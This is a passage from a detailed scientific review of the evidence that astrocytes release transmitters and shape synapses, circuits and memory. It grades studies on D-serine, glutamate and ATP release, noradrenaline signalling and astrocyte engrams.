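Another form of LTP at the same synapses apparently does require IP3R2. *Astrocytes Mediate In Vivo Cholinergic-Induced Synaptic Plasticity* examined LTP that depends on acetylcholine, and Savtchouk and Volterra report that this LTP was absent in mice without IP3R2. *Impairments in remote memory* (2019) also found an abnormality in hippocampal slices from such mice, and extra D-serine prevented it.

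These mice lack the IP3R2 receptor from conception, which weakens both the positive and the negative results. According to *Astrocyte store released calcium modulates structural synapse development and circuit output*, two-week-old mice without IP3R2 have abnormal activity in genes that shape synapses. A difference between adult mice with and without the receptor might therefore have arisen during early development, and a lack of difference might mean that the brain compensated.

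Calcium could also alter synapses without any transmitter release. *Recent molecular approaches to understanding astrocyte function in vivo* describes experiments in which astrocyte calcium sped up a pump that draws potassium into the cell. This lowered the potassium level outside the cell, which changed the excitatory currents in nearby neurons. The effect was missing in mice without IP3R2. Li and colleagues report that researchers later saw a similar change in the MrgA1 mice, where activating the receptor increased the astrocytes' uptake of both potassium and glutamate. So the stimulus that produced no detectable gliotransmission still made astrocytes change their surroundings. Under Carlsmith's test, that change counts as much as the release of a transmitter.

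### Freezing calcium in one astrocyte

Also in 2010, Henneberger and colleagues reported the opposite result at the same CA3–CA1 synapses. In brain slices, they used a fine glass pipette to fill individual astrocytes with a solution that held their calcium at 50 to 80 nanomolar, so it could not change much in response to neurons.

LTP at these synapses requires the NMDA receptor, which opens only when either D-serine or glycine is bound to it along with glutamate. *d-Serine's Journey Between Stars and Synapses*, a first-hand retrospective, describes an experiment in which the team held an astrocyte's calcium constant. NMDA receptors responded less at synapses within that astrocyte's territory, and LTP there was impaired. Adding D-serine to the slice restored both.

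The team then put a fragment of tetanus toxin into an astrocyte. The fragment cuts a protein that cells use to release the contents of vesicles, the small sacs in which neurons store transmitter. The fragment again impaired LTP. It is too large to pass through gap junctions into neighboring astrocytes, and synapses in the neighbors' territories kept their normal LTP. Each astrocyte therefore seemed to control plasticity across its own patch of tissue.

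Skeptics raised two objections. The first, from *Calcium Signaling and Gliotransmission in Normal vs. Reactive Astrocytes*, is that chemicals that bind calcium interfere with an astrocyte's resting calcium level as well as its calcium response to neurons. Synapses might then change because the astrocyte's normal upkeep had failed. The solution Henneberger used partly meets this objection because it held calcium at a chosen level instead of removing it, but it would still have suppressed the small calcium fluctuations of a resting cell.

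The more serious objection, which Wolosker and colleagues made in 2016, is that neurons produce most of the D-serine. Fiacco and McCarthy count the demise of the D-serine hypothesis among their evidence against gliotransmission. Papouin, Henneberger and colleagues defended astrocytes as a source in *Astroglial versus Neuronal D-Serine* (2017).

Restoring LTP with added D-serine shows that the synapses were short of D-serine, but not which cell had stopped supplying it. A disturbed astrocyte might, for example, give neurons less L-serine, the raw material for D-serine. A better test is to stop D-serine production inside the astrocyte. Sahlender, Savtchouk and Volterra (2014), in *What do we know about gliotransmitter release from astrocytes?*, describe how Henneberger's team did this with a drug that inhibits the enzyme responsible. The D-serine already in the cell lasted a long time, but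 LTP failed once repeated stimulation had used it up. This result is hard to explain unless the astrocyte both makes and stores D-serine, or the drug escaped into neurons.

Genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. Robin et al. (2018) deleted the endocannabinoid receptor CB1 from the astrocytes of mice. The deletion reduced the binding of D-serine or glycine to NMDA receptors in the hippocampus and impaired both LTP and memory for objects. Raising D-serine fully restored both. The rescue has the same limitation as Henneberger's, but the deletion does place the cause in astrocytes. *d-Cycloserine enhances the bidirectional range of NMDAR-dependent hippocampal synaptic plasticity* also concluded that astrocytes were the most probable source.

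Astrocytes may supply D-serine continuously instead of releasing it in response to activity at particular synapses. According to *Astrocyte IP3R2-dependent Ca2+ signaling is not a major modulator of neuronal pathways*, calcium entering through the TRPA1 channel regulates D-serine release, and this calcium enters whether or not neurons are active. Savtchouk and Volterra cite evidence that the astrocytes' contribution to LTP varies with the time of day. Both observations are consistent with a background level of D-serine that changes slowly and determines how readily synapses can learn.

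### Blocking release from vesicles

A neuron releases transmitter when a vesicle fuses with the cell's outer membrane and empties into the space outside, a process called exocytosis. Proteins known as SNAREs pull the two membranes together. If astrocytes release transmitters the same way, disabling their SNAREs should stop the release.

Pascual and colleagues used this idea in 2005 to make the mouse now called dnSNARE. Its astrocytes make a defective piece of the SNARE protein VAMP2 that competes with the working version and so blocks fusion. Many laboratories have since used the mouse. Sahlender and colleagues report that its astrocytes generally released less ATP, but that the evidence for reduced release of glutamate or D-serine was less clear. In 2023 Abreu, Gomes and colleagues used the mouse to study the CA3–CA1 synapses again and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Astrocytes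 control hippocampal synaptic plasticity through the vesicular-dependent release of D-serine*.

In 2014 Fujita and colleagues reported that neurons in these mice also made the defective protein. This could invalidate the results. Neurons need SNAREs to release their own transmitters, so even if only some neurons made the protein, it might have caused the changes in synapses that researchers had attributed to astrocytes. Two later groups found the protein only in astrocytes, according to Savtchouk and Volterra. Neurons may have made the protein in some colonies of mice and not others, so researchers who use the dnSNARE mouse should check their own animals.

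Even a clear result would leave doubts, because adult hippocampal astrocytes contain little VAMP2 and a lot of a related protein, VAMP3, which the defective piece probably disrupts too. VAMP3 also helps routinely deliver proteins to the cell surface, perhaps including the channels and transporters that an astrocyte needs for its maintenance work. Sahlender and colleagues add that the gene is switched on over several weeks, long enough for other systems to adjust. They have similar concerns about a second line, the iBot mouse, in which a botulinum toxin cuts both proteins. Its makers did not properly show that the toxin was working in astrocytes.

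Putting toxin into one astrocyte through a pipette avoids the problem of leaky gene expression and leaves no time for compensation. Jourdain and colleagues did this in 2007 in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. When they stimulated an astrocyte electrically, nearby axon endings released transmitter more often within seconds. Soaking up the astrocyte's calcium prevented the effect, as did the tetanus toxin fragment, but an inactive version of the fragment did not. The team traced the effect to glutamate acting on NMDA receptors on the axon endings.

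These controls are good evidence that calcium can drive exocytosis in an astrocyte. They do not show that it normally does, because the astrocytes were stimulated with current from an electrode, which does not happen naturally in a living brain.

Sahlender and colleagues also describe an experiment in the cortex that detected ATP release as it happened. Within hundreds of milliseconds of astrocyte activation, neurons with ATP receptors showed small currents whose sizes fell into regular steps, as if each came from one vesicle. *Calcium Signaling and Gliotransmission in Normal vs. Reactive Astrocytes* offers evidence against ATP release. Fiacco's group stimulated MrgA1 in slices and then applied DHPG, which acts on the astrocytes' own glutamate receptors. Of 75 astrocytes, 50 responded to both and 24 to only one. If the responding cells had released much ATP, it should have activated the ATP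 receptors on their unresponsive neighbors and raised calcium there too. The test excludes large amounts of ATP spreading from cell to cell, but it would miss a smaller release that reached only the nearest synapses.

Astrocytes may release some transmitter through channels instead of vesicles. Bestrophin-1, a channel that calcium helps to open, appears to release glutamate from hippocampal astrocytes and GABA from glia in the cerebellum. This release is slow. In separated or cultured cells, glutamate appeared 10 to 20 seconds after stimulation, whereas vesicles in cultured astrocytes fused within tens of milliseconds. A model of bestrophin-1 release could therefore update hundreds of times less often than a model of the fastest vesicle release.

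### A minority of astrocytes that release glutamate

Glutamate was the most contentious transmitter because astrocytes seemed unable to package it. Neurons load glutamate into vesicles with proteins called vesicular glutamate transporters, or VGLUTs. *Lack of evidence for vesicular glutamate transporter expression in mouse astrocytes* (2013) failed to find them, as did surveys of the genes active in astrocytes. Skeptics added that astrocytes quickly convert glutamate into another substance, leaving little to load.

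Savtchouk and Volterra countered that a release site could work with fewer than ten vesicles, each carrying about ten VGLUT molecules, so few that a broad survey of genes might miss them. They conceded that a final answer would require mice with VGLUTs deleted only in astrocytes. Volterra's laboratory then did that experiment and several others in *Specialized astrocytes mediate glutamatergic gliotransmission in the CNS* (de Ceglia, Ledonne and colleagues, 2023). Quanta Magazine's *These Cells Spark Electricity in the Brain. They’re Not Neurons* (2023) called the result the best proof yet that astrocytes can signal.

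De Ceglia and colleagues first combined eight databases of gene activity in individual cells from the mouse hippocampus. The astrocytes fell into nine groups. One group expressed the usual astrocyte genes and also several that neurons use to release glutamate, including the gene for VGLUT1. A similar group appeared in three sets of human data. The researchers argue that the neuronal RNA was not debris from the pieces of synapses that astrocytes engulf, because the group was not rich in the genes for engulfing material and also appeared in data from isolated cell nuclei, which exclude RNA from the rest of the cell.

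The researchers then looked for the glutamate itself. They used slices of the dentate gyrus in which astrocytes carried two added genes, one for a surface protein that glows when glutamate binds to it and one for an artificial receptor that raises calcium when a designer drug is present. They silenced the synapses with other drugs so that neurons would not be the source of any glutamate, then gave each astrocyte six short puffs of the designer drug. Glutamate appeared within a second around 9 of 24 cells, repeatedly and at the same small spots. In separate mice, the drug raised calcium in every astrocyte tested, so evidently all the astrocytes could produce the calcium signal but only some could release glutamate in response.

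A drug that activates P2Y1, one of the astrocytes' own receptors, also caused release from 6 of 18 cells, but from none of 20 that lacked the receptor. Deleting VGLUT1 from astrocytes cut the number that responded to the designer drug to 3 of 23, and those three responded weakly, which is strong evidence for release from vesicles. In the visual cortex of awake mice, acetylcholine or the designer drug increased local glutamate events around 6 of 19 astrocytes.

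The team also checked whether the cells with the right genes were the ones that released glutamate. They imaged 20 astrocytes and then measured their gene activity. Gene activity matched the imaging for 3 of the 4 cells that had responded and 14 of the 16 that had not. This is a good match, but four responders is a very small sample.

To find out whether the glutamate affects synapses, de Ceglia and colleagues compared pairs of sites about 200 micrometers apart in the dentate gyrus. One site in each pair contained an astrocyte without VGLUT1, and LTP was weaker there on average across 16 slices from 12 mice. The p-value was 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result needs repeating. Mice with VGLUT1 deleted throughout their astrocytes learned to fear a chamber where they had received shocks, but a day later they showed less fear of it than normal mice. They also had more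 seizures when given a seizure-inducing drug.

The effect was different in the substantia nigra, a midbrain region that helps control movement. Astrocytes there rely on a related transporter, VGLUT2, and removing it made excitatory signals reach the dopamine neurons more often. A drug that activates certain glutamate receptors on the incoming axons reversed this increase, and a drug that blocks those receptors caused the same increase in normal mice. Astrocyte glutamate therefore appears to restrain these synapses, whereas it promotes LTP in the dentate gyrus.

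The study helps explain the earlier disagreements. A survey that blends RNA from a whole brain region dilutes the contribution of a few unusual cells. An electrode that picks up signals from many synapses might likewise miss release at a few small spots, which could explain the null results that Fiacco and McCarthy cite from experiments with the same kind of artificial receptor.

De Ceglia and colleagues also did not directly show that ordinary synaptic activity makes astrocytes release glutamate. In the imaging experiments, they had to silence synapses to be sure that the glutamate came from astrocytes. Synapses were active in the deletion experiments, but there the team measured the effects of losing VGLUTs, not glutamate release itself. The conclusions from those experiments also depend on the deletion having spared neurons, the same issue that Fujita raised about the dnSNARE mouse. The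 team checked for this and found that it had.

The proportion of releasing cells in these samples can't be applied to the whole brain. About a third of the astrocytes responded to the drugs in slices, and 28 of the 85 whose genes the team read individually belonged to the glutamate group. But the team took these cells from a part of the dentate gyrus chosen because they expected to find many releasing cells there. Even within the hippocampus, releasing cells were more common toward the top than the bottom. De Ceglia and colleagues describe them as a small minority and say that no one has yet mapped them across the whole brain.

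### How well each claim stands up

The grades below are judgments of the evidence about healthy adult tissue. "Strong" means different methods agree and the main objections have been answered. "Moderate" means the evidence is good but an important objection remains. "Weak" means the evidence is limited or comes mostly from artificial conditions.

| Claim | Grade | What decides the grade |
|---|---|---|
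| Active neurons raise astrocyte calcium | Strong | Recordings in awake animals; both sides accept it |
| Calcium can make some astrocytes release transmitters | Strong | Both sides accept that experimenters can cause it |
| Natural calcium events cause release | Moderate | Natural receptors trigger it, but mostly under added drugs |
| The released transmitter changes synapses | Moderate | Changes in LTP after alterations to astrocytes alone |
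| The whole chain operates at a typical synapse | Weak | Normal LTP without IP3R2; only some astrocytes release glutamate |
| Astrocytes release glutamate | Moderate, for a minority of cells | Imaging and VGLUT deletion, largely from one laboratory |
| Astrocytes control the supply of D-serine | Moderate | Experiments inside single astrocytes; the source remains in dispute |
| Astrocytes release ATP | Moderate | Signs of release from vesicles; less release in dnSNARE mice |
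| Astrocytes release GABA | Weak | Mainly evidence for one channel in the cerebellum |

ATP release would deserve a similar grade even without the evidence from dnSNARE mice, because separate evidence shows that noradrenaline can prompt astrocytes to release ATP, which then breaks down into adenosine and quiets synapses.

Skeptics were right that gliotransmission is not a standard feature of every synapse, but the early null results did not rule it out, as proponents argued. *Calcium Signaling and Gliotransmission in Normal vs. Reactive Astrocytes* suggests another possible compromise, that calcium causes release only when inflammatory molecules are also present, as they are in damaged or diseased tissue. This could explain some positive results in brain slices, because cutting a slice injures the brain and such molecules can appear within minutes of an injury. The idea fits less well with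 the effects of VGLUT deletion on memory in otherwise healthy mice.

### Signs of weak evidence

The most common weakness of these studies is artificial stimulation. Touching an astrocyte with a pipette, passing current into it or flooding it with calcium can show that release is possible, but provides little evidence of how often it happens. The best studies also activate a natural receptor, as de Ceglia's did with P2Y1, and then remove that receptor from astrocytes to confirm that the response disappears.

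Astrocytes grown in a dish change which genes they use. For example, they contain VAMP2, which is scarce in astrocytes of the adult hippocampus. Calcium waves that pass from cell to cell are also easy to produce in culture, but Fiacco's group found no sign of them in healthy hippocampal slices. Speeds measured in culture, such as vesicles fusing within tens of milliseconds, may therefore not apply to the brain. Slices are closer to normal tissue, but *Revealing the contribution of astrocytes to glutamatergic neuronal transmission*, a review sympathetic to gliotransmission, lists the field's reliance on both cultures and slices as a limitation.

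Drugs often act on more than their intended target. Evans Blue, a dye that blocks VGLUTs, abolished one form of plasticity when researchers put it into cortical astrocytes, but Sahlender and colleagues describe such blockers as poorly selective. Deleting a gene from astrocytes in one group of mice and from neurons in another gives more convincing evidence. When researchers deleted the CB1 receptor gene this way, plasticity and memory changed only in the mice whose astrocytes lacked the receptor, although neurons normally have far more of it.

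For years researchers treated slow inward currents, which are unusually long electrical events in neurons, as a sign that astrocytes were releasing glutamate. But Xin and Bonci (2018), in *Functional Astrocyte Heterogeneity and Implications for Their Role in Shaping Neurotransmission*, cite a later study that found no relationship between these currents and astrocyte activity. Studies that rely on the currents without measuring glutamate directly may have been counting events that neurons produce on their own.

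## What astrocyte signals do to circuits and behavior

Most experiments on gliotransmission tested one step at a time, usually in brain slices. Other researchers have started from an animal's behavior and looked for astrocyte signals that change it. Their clearest results involve noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine), which neurons release when an animal is alert or struggling. Their results on memory are newer and more disputed.

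What each study adds to the computing estimate is what the astrocyte computes, how many synapses that affects and how often it changes.

### Zebrafish that give up swimming

A larval zebrafish swims in the direction the scene around it is moving, which helps it hold its place in a current. Researchers can trigger this behavior in a fish fixed in gel, with its tail free, by projecting moving stripes beneath it. Normally they shift the stripes backward whenever the fish flicks its tail, as if it had swum forward. If they remove this feedback, the fish sees no progress from its swimming. It first swims harder, then goes passive for tens of seconds.

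In 2019 Mu and colleagues traced this passivity to glia. When swimming fails, some hindbrain neurons release noradrenaline, which raises calcium in radial astroglia, fish cells that resemble mammalian astrocytes. The astroglia then activate inhibitory neurons that suppress swimming. The calcium builds up over repeated failures, so its level is in effect a running total of them.

*Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (Chen, Duque and colleagues, 2025) shows how the astroglia influence those neurons. The experiments first separated the burst of effort from the passivity that follows. Fish given prazosin, which blocks the alpha-1 receptors through which noradrenaline raises astroglial calcium, struggled as hard as untreated fish but spent less time passive. A drug that blocks beta receptors, another type of noradrenaline receptor, greatly reduced the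 burst of effort. Astroglial calcium therefore seems necessary for the passivity but not for the burst of effort.

Prazosin acts on every cell with alpha-1 receptors, so the team also bred fish whose astroglia made an extra pump that removes calcium. These fish had smaller calcium rises during futile swimming and stayed passive for less time. Their astroglia still produced small local calcium events, which suggests that the behavior depends on the large signal.

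The astroglia appear to signal by releasing ATP. Chen and colleagues put one fluorescent sensor inside the astroglia to detect calcium and another on their outer surface to detect ATP. During futile swimming, both signals rose quickly throughout the hindbrain and took tens of seconds to fall back. Two results suggest that the ATP came from the astroglia, although the outer sensor could also have detected ATP from neurons. Every astroglial calcium event came with a rise in ATP, whereas neuronal activity did not reliably predict one. Activating the astroglia also still raised ATP when the team silenced the neurons with a drug.

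ATP suppresses swimming indirectly, after enzymes outside the cells break it down to adenosine, which activates the inhibitory neurons. Blocking one of these enzymes reduced passivity, as did caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors. Blocking ATP's own receptors did not. In five fish, caffeine also weakened and shortened the inhibitory neurons' response to a struggle. Some response remained, either because the caffeine did not block every receptor or because the neurons have another source of input.

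Noradrenaline thus starts the burst of effort and later ends it by a slower route. Continuously stimulating the noradrenaline neurons makes a fish stop swimming within a few seconds. The astroglia respond over a wide area and largely in unison, so a model could represent this computation with one running total for a large group of cells. Chen and colleagues note that the effect could still vary by region, for example if some regions have more adenosine receptors or if local neuronal activity changes the astroglia's sensitivity to noradrenaline.

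The same neurons help fish respond to low oxygen. In *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use*, researchers destroyed these neurons with a laser. Low oxygen then had almost no effect on fast activity in neurons or astroglia, and it changed the fish's swimming much less. But killing the neurons deprives every cell of their noradrenaline, so the experiment cannot show how much of the response depends on astroglia.

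Chen and colleagues propose that the pathway from noradrenaline to adenosine is a general way to suppress activity after a delay. They cite evidence that astroglia also drive the quiet phases of other behaviors, including sleep, in which adenosine has a long-recognized role. Sleep and wakefulness alternate over hours in many animals, so this function would need even less frequent updates than the swimming response.

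### Weaker synapses in the mouse hippocampus

Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, found a similar pathway in mice. They recorded from the synapses between CA3 and CA1 in slices of adult hippocampus. Much of the dispute over gliotransmission had been about these synapses. Researchers already knew that noradrenaline weakens them but generally assumed that it acted on the neurons.

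Lefton's team recorded from single synapses and found that noradrenaline made the sending neuron fail more often to release transmitter, but each successful release produced a current of normal size.

They then deleted the relevant noradrenaline receptor, alpha-1A, from neurons in some mice and from astrocytes in others. Noradrenaline still weakened synapses in mice with the neuronal deletion, but in mice with the astrocyte deletion it neither raised astrocyte calcium nor weakened synapses. The targeted neurons had lost only about 46% of the intact gene, and the targeted astrocytes about 37%. Surviving receptors in neurons are unlikely to explain why synapses still weakened after the neuronal deletion, because a smaller measured loss in astrocytes eliminated the effect.

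Suppressing astrocyte calcium by three different methods also removed most of the effect. One method cut the calcium response to noradrenaline by 75% and left 21% of the usual weakening. This remaining weakening averaged 4.8%, so noradrenaline normally reduced synaptic strength by about 23% (4.8 ÷ 0.21). Lefton and colleagues attribute the remainder to calcium that their methods did not suppress. They acknowledge that noradrenaline might instead have a small direct effect on neurons, but the receptor deletions are evidence against this.

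As in the fish, adenosine carries the signal. Noradrenaline had no effect when the team blocked the adenosine A1 receptor or added an enzyme that destroys adenosine. It also had no effect in mice that lack the enzyme for the last step in turning ATP outside cells into adenosine, although synapses in those mice still responded normally to added adenosine.

In fish, adenosine excites neurons that inhibit movement, mainly through A2B receptors. In the mouse hippocampus, it acts on A1 receptors at the axon endings and reduces transmitter release. Both effects reduce activity in the circuit, but Lefton's slice experiments could not show how the weaker synapses affect a mouse's behavior.

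The mouse result seems to conflict with the MrgA1 experiments, in which Fiacco's group raised astrocyte calcium at the same synapses and found no change. Both results could be correct if ATP release requires calcium plus something else in the astrocyte that noradrenaline triggers and MrgA1 does not. Differences in the size or timing of the calcium rises might also explain the results.

To see how quickly natural noradrenaline acts, Lefton's team used light to stimulate axons from the locus coeruleus once a second for ten minutes. The synapses weakened modestly within 20 seconds, stayed weaker throughout the stimulation and recovered within two minutes after it ended. The team tested the synapses only once every 20 seconds, so the weakening may have begun sooner.

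The signal covered many synapses. When the researchers added noradrenaline to a slice, calcium rose throughout nearly every astrocyte in a square area about 300 micrometers wide. If each astrocyte is 50 micrometers across, a single layer in that area holds about 6 × 6 = 36 astrocytes. Lefton and colleagues cite 100,000 synapses per astrocyte, so these 36 would surround about 3.6 million synapses. The field recordings average over many synapses, so individual synapses may have weakened by different amounts.

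### A gate on other transmitters

Flies use octopamine and tyramine much as vertebrates use noradrenaline. The review *More Than Mortar* describes a 2016 study in which Ma and colleagues found that these substances raise calcium in fly astrocytes. The astrocytes then release a substance, possibly ATP, that quiets nearby dopamine neurons through adenosine receptors. Fly larvae need this pathway for normal startle responses and for moving toward or away from chemicals.

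In *GPCR signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity*, Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) found that these signals also control whether fly astrocytes can respond to other neurotransmitters. The signals let astrocytes respond to transmitters that normally have no effect on them. The team found similar gating in rodent astrocytes.

Such a gate might explain some of the disagreement about how readily astrocytes respond to neurons. Astrocytes in slices and in anesthetized animals receive less noradrenaline, so their gates might be mostly closed. Rupprecht's recordings in mice fit this idea, since calcium events were more likely to fade before reaching the cell body when the mouse's arousal was low.

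*TrpML-mediated astrocyte microdomain Ca2+ transients regulate astrocyte–tracheal interactions* examined small, local calcium events in fly astrocytes. Adding glutamate, acetylcholine or GABA did not change how often they occurred, as one would expect if the gate is normally closed. Tyramine made them about 40% more frequent, but they occurred at the usual rate in mutant flies that make neither tyramine nor octopamine, so they do not depend on those signals. The study found that they affect how astrocytes interact with tracheae, the tubes that carry air through a fly's body. A local calcium event therefore need not be a response to a synapse or a signal to one, and counting every such event as synaptic computation would make the estimate too high.

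Mathematically, a gate multiplies each incoming signal by a number between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). Because noradrenaline reaches many cells at once, one gate value could plausibly apply to a whole astrocyte or a group of them. The signals that pass through the gate may still need separate values, and the gating experiments don't show how many.

Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026) argues that models containing only neurons leave out a crucial layer of regulation. The fish and mouse experiments support that argument better than they support the headline. In both animals, astrocytes are an essential intermediate step between neurons. Neurons release the noradrenaline that activates the astrocytes, and the astrocytes' adenosine then changes what other neurons do.

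### Astrocytes tagged during learning

Neuroscientists use the word engram for a group of neurons that are active during learning, change in lasting ways and become active again during recall. To find these neurons, they often look for expression of *Fos*, a gene that many cells switch on after strong stimulation. Some researchers now think certain astrocytes belong to the engram too.

Experiments have shown that changing astrocyte activity can change memory. A review by Yamamoto and Takano describes experiments in which researchers gave hippocampal astrocytes an artificial receptor and activated it while mice learned to fear a chamber. Synapses strengthened more than usual, and the mice had better long-term memory. Another review, *Astrocytes in Fear Memory Processing*, describes the role of astrocytes in extinction, in which an animal stops fearing a place after repeated visits without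 a shock. Suppressing astrocyte calcium activity in CA1 impaired extinction, and enhancing that activity improved it. Donepezil, a drug that slows the breakdown of acetylcholine, increased both calcium activity and extinction.

These experiments show that astrocytes can influence learning, but an astrocyte could do this without storing anything about what the animal learned. For example, it could make all nearby synapses easier to change by supplying more D-serine.

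In a study published in *Nature*, Williamson and colleagues built a genetic system that permanently labels only astrocytes that have switched on *Fos*. According to *Recent optical approaches for anatomical and functional dissection of neuron–astrocyte circuitry*, they activated the system in mice with the drug tamoxifen and then trained the animals to fear a chamber, which labeled a subset of hippocampal astrocytes. The labeled cells had larger and longer calcium events and interacted preferentially with engram neurons.

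The labeled group made up about 2–4% of hippocampal astrocytes, according to Yamamoto and Takano. Reactivating it was enough to make mice behave as if they remembered the shock. The labeled astrocytes also contained more NFIA, a protein that controls the activity of other genes. Deleting NFIA from these cells impaired recall.

The reactivation result has another possible explanation. If the labeled astrocytes sit close to engram neurons, stimulating the astrocytes may excite those neurons, which could hold the entire memory. The NFIA result avoids this problem because the experiment removed a protein instead of adding a stimulus. But NFIA controls many genes, so losing it could disturb an astrocyte's normal functions and impair recall indirectly.

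The review *Astrocytes as Active Participants in Memory* reports that a second group also built a tool to label and control the astrocytes that are active during a task. It describes the existence of astrocyte engrams as a question that researchers have only begun to study. The Transmitter's *Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’* (2026) also describes astrocytes' role in recall as unproven, and attributes this to a lack of tools.

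Mice without IP3R2 provide part of the case for skepticism. Yamamoto and Takano note that these mice show largely normal complex behavior, which would be surprising if memory depended on large calcium events in astrocytes. The same objections apply to this result as to the mice's normal LTP, and astrocytes could store information in some form other than calcium.

### A trace that appears at recall

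Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues (2025), in *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, found evidence for such a form. They labeled astrocytes that switched on *Fos* and counted them in 677 regions covering about 81% of the mouse brain. The mice spent three days getting used to the test conditions. On the fourth day they received three foot shocks in a chamber, and some returned to it a day later.

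*Fos* increased in neurons during both the shocks and the return visit. In astrocytes it barely changed during the shocks but increased in many regions during recall, especially in the amygdala, which is important for fear. Mice that stayed in their home cages on the second day did not show this increase, so it was not just a delayed reaction to the shocks. The brain-wide comparison used only four to six mice per group, but separate experiments on the amygdala showed the same pattern.

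Among the brain regions that previous work had linked to the fear engram, those with a larger increase in neuronal *Fos* at recall also tended to have a larger increase in astrocytic *Fos*. The correlation was 0.56, so the neuronal increase statistically accounts for about a third (0.56² = 0.31) of the variation in the astrocytic increase between regions.

In cultured astrocytes, noradrenaline raised the level of the protein that *Fos* encodes, acting through beta receptors and an internal messenger molecule called cAMP. Raising calcium alone had no effect, but it strengthened the response to noradrenaline. In living mice, stimulating neurons in the amygdala and locus coeruleus together increased the number of labeled astrocytes. Silencing either group during recall reduced the number, as did silencing only the engram neurons.

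Dewa and colleagues propose a process with two steps:

1. After a frightening experience, amygdala astrocytes make more of two noradrenaline receptors. The change develops over about a day.
2. During recall, engram neurons nearby become active and the locus coeruleus releases noradrenaline. Astrocytes that receive both signals switch on *Fos* and make more of IGFBP2, a protein that can affect neurons.

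The first step makes the astrocyte more sensitive for a limited time, and the second detects whether two signals arrive together. Recordings from the amygdala support the proposal. Noradrenaline and astrocyte cAMP both rose more and for longer during recall than during training, while calcium events became more frequent but smaller. A model that tracked only calcium would therefore miss much of the proposed mechanism, and mice without IP3R2 might still have it.

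The team also used drugs and genetic methods to interfere with the astrocytes' signaling, which altered the neuronal engram and changed how stable and precise the memory was. In the commentary *Beyond neurons*, Bakr and Salama (2026) suggest that this result may help explain why some memories last while others fade, which the reactivation of engram neurons does not fully explain. On this account, astrocytes could mark a memory as worth keeping while neurons store its content.

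Dewa's results conflict in one respect with those of Williamson, who found *Fos* in hippocampal astrocytes after training, before any recall. Dewa and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the three days of familiarization, which Williamson's mice had not had. When they tested this by shocking mice in an unfamiliar chamber, *Fos* appeared in astrocytes across many regions, including CA1. They concluded that Williamson's study had probably labeled astrocytes responding to novelty.

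This is a good reason to doubt that every labeled astrocyte belongs to a fear memory. Novelty alone doesn't fully explain Williamson's results, because it wouldn't predict that reactivating the cells brings back fear. But *Fos* isn't specific to memory. When Dewa's team exposed mice to light after a period in darkness, they labeled about 22 times as many astrocytes in the visual cortex as in the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch.

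The changes are slow. Fos protein levels were high 1.5 hours after recall and had partly declined by 6 hours, while the receptor changes took about a day. The labeling experiments don't show that a labeled astrocyte affects some of its many synapses differently from others.

### Calcium sequences after a shock

In September 2026, Senne, Ramirez and colleagues reported a faster signal during fear learning. *Your brain's support cells keep their own time* (Hunterton, 2026) describes the experiment. The team fitted 14 mice with miniature microscopes that recorded calcium in CA1 astrocytes while the animals moved freely. Each mouse spent about five and a half minutes in a chamber and received four brief shocks. On a later day, it went into the same chamber or a new one, without shocks.

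After a shock, astrocytes reached their calcium peaks in a consistent order. Most peaks came within a few seconds, but the full sequence lasted tens of seconds. Similar sequences appeared when mice returned to the original chamber without another shock, but the researchers did not detect them in the new chamber.

The pattern resembles the activity of time cells, hippocampal neurons that fire in sequence and so indicate how much time has passed since an event. If astrocytes do the same, they compute the time since the shock. This would require at least one value per astrocyte, because a single value for a whole region could not represent an order among its cells.

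Rupprecht, however, found that the activity of most astrocytes in view rises and falls together. The two findings are compatible if the cells share a large common signal but peak at slightly different times. A correlation of 0.72 leaves room for such differences.

The sequences may also be a by-product of neuronal activity. Astrocyte calcium follows the firing of nearby neurons with a delay, so neurons that fire in a consistent order could produce a slower sequence in the astrocytes around them. Nobody blocked the sequences to see whether memory suffered. Mice also froze slightly less during a sequence, which complicates any simple connection with fear. The sequences tended to occur as the animals switched from one behavior to another.

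Hunterton points out that the microscopes recorded large, slow events in cell bodies and missed activity in the fine branches. The study can therefore support giving each astrocyte its own value, but it cannot show whether a model needs several values per astrocyte.

### Whole astrocytes or single synapses

The experiments on behavior suggest several kinds of computation, most of which involve whole cells or larger groups:

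| Study | What the astrocytes seem to compute | Smallest unit with support | How fast it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, zebrafish | Running total of failed swims, then a brake | Large groups of cells | Seconds to tens of seconds |
| Lefton and colleagues, mouse slices | Reduction in synaptic strength | Whole astrocytes, usually many together | Within 20 s to start; up to 2 min to end |
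| Guttenplan and colleagues, flies and rodent cells | Gate on responses to other transmitters | Probably whole astrocytes | Not established |
| Williamson and colleagues, mouse hippocampus | Tag left by an experience | Whole astrocytes, about 2–4% of them | Probably once per experience |
| Dewa and colleagues, mouse brain | Test for two signals together, then a tag | Whole astrocytes | Hours to days |
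| Senne and colleagues, mouse hippocampus | Time since a shock, if the sequences have a function | Whole astrocytes | Seconds |

None of these studies shows an astrocyte altering behavior by changing one synapse without affecting its neighbors. Lefton's recordings from single synapses come closest in scale, but the noradrenaline reached the whole slice. The recordings therefore show how an individual synapse weakens when astrocytes all around it respond, but they don't show that an astrocyte can act on that synapse alone.

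The methods in these studies could hardly have detected astrocytes controlling single synapses. *Fos* labels an entire cell, a drug in the bath reaches every synapse in the slice, and the microscopes in Senne's study recorded mainly cell bodies. The lack of behavioral evidence for such control is therefore weak evidence against it.

The best support for finer control comes from work on synapses. Yamamoto and Takano describe microdomains as units that can sense and adjust individual synapses, although they call synaptic specificity a major unresolved issue. They cite work by Covelo and Araque on how a single astrocyte responds to different patterns of neuronal activity. About a second of activity, or activity at up to 20 spikes per second, led to glutamate release and temporarily strengthened synapses. Faster activity, or activity lasting 30 to 90 seconds, strengthened synapses at first and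 then weakened them through adenosine.

A response like this would let an astrocyte treat brief and sustained activity differently, perhaps separately in different parts of the cell. But even the brief pattern lasts far longer than a spike, so the result fits better with astrocytes summarizing recent local activity than with them performing a calculation for every spike. The leaflet anatomy also supports this, since most synapses share a leaflet.

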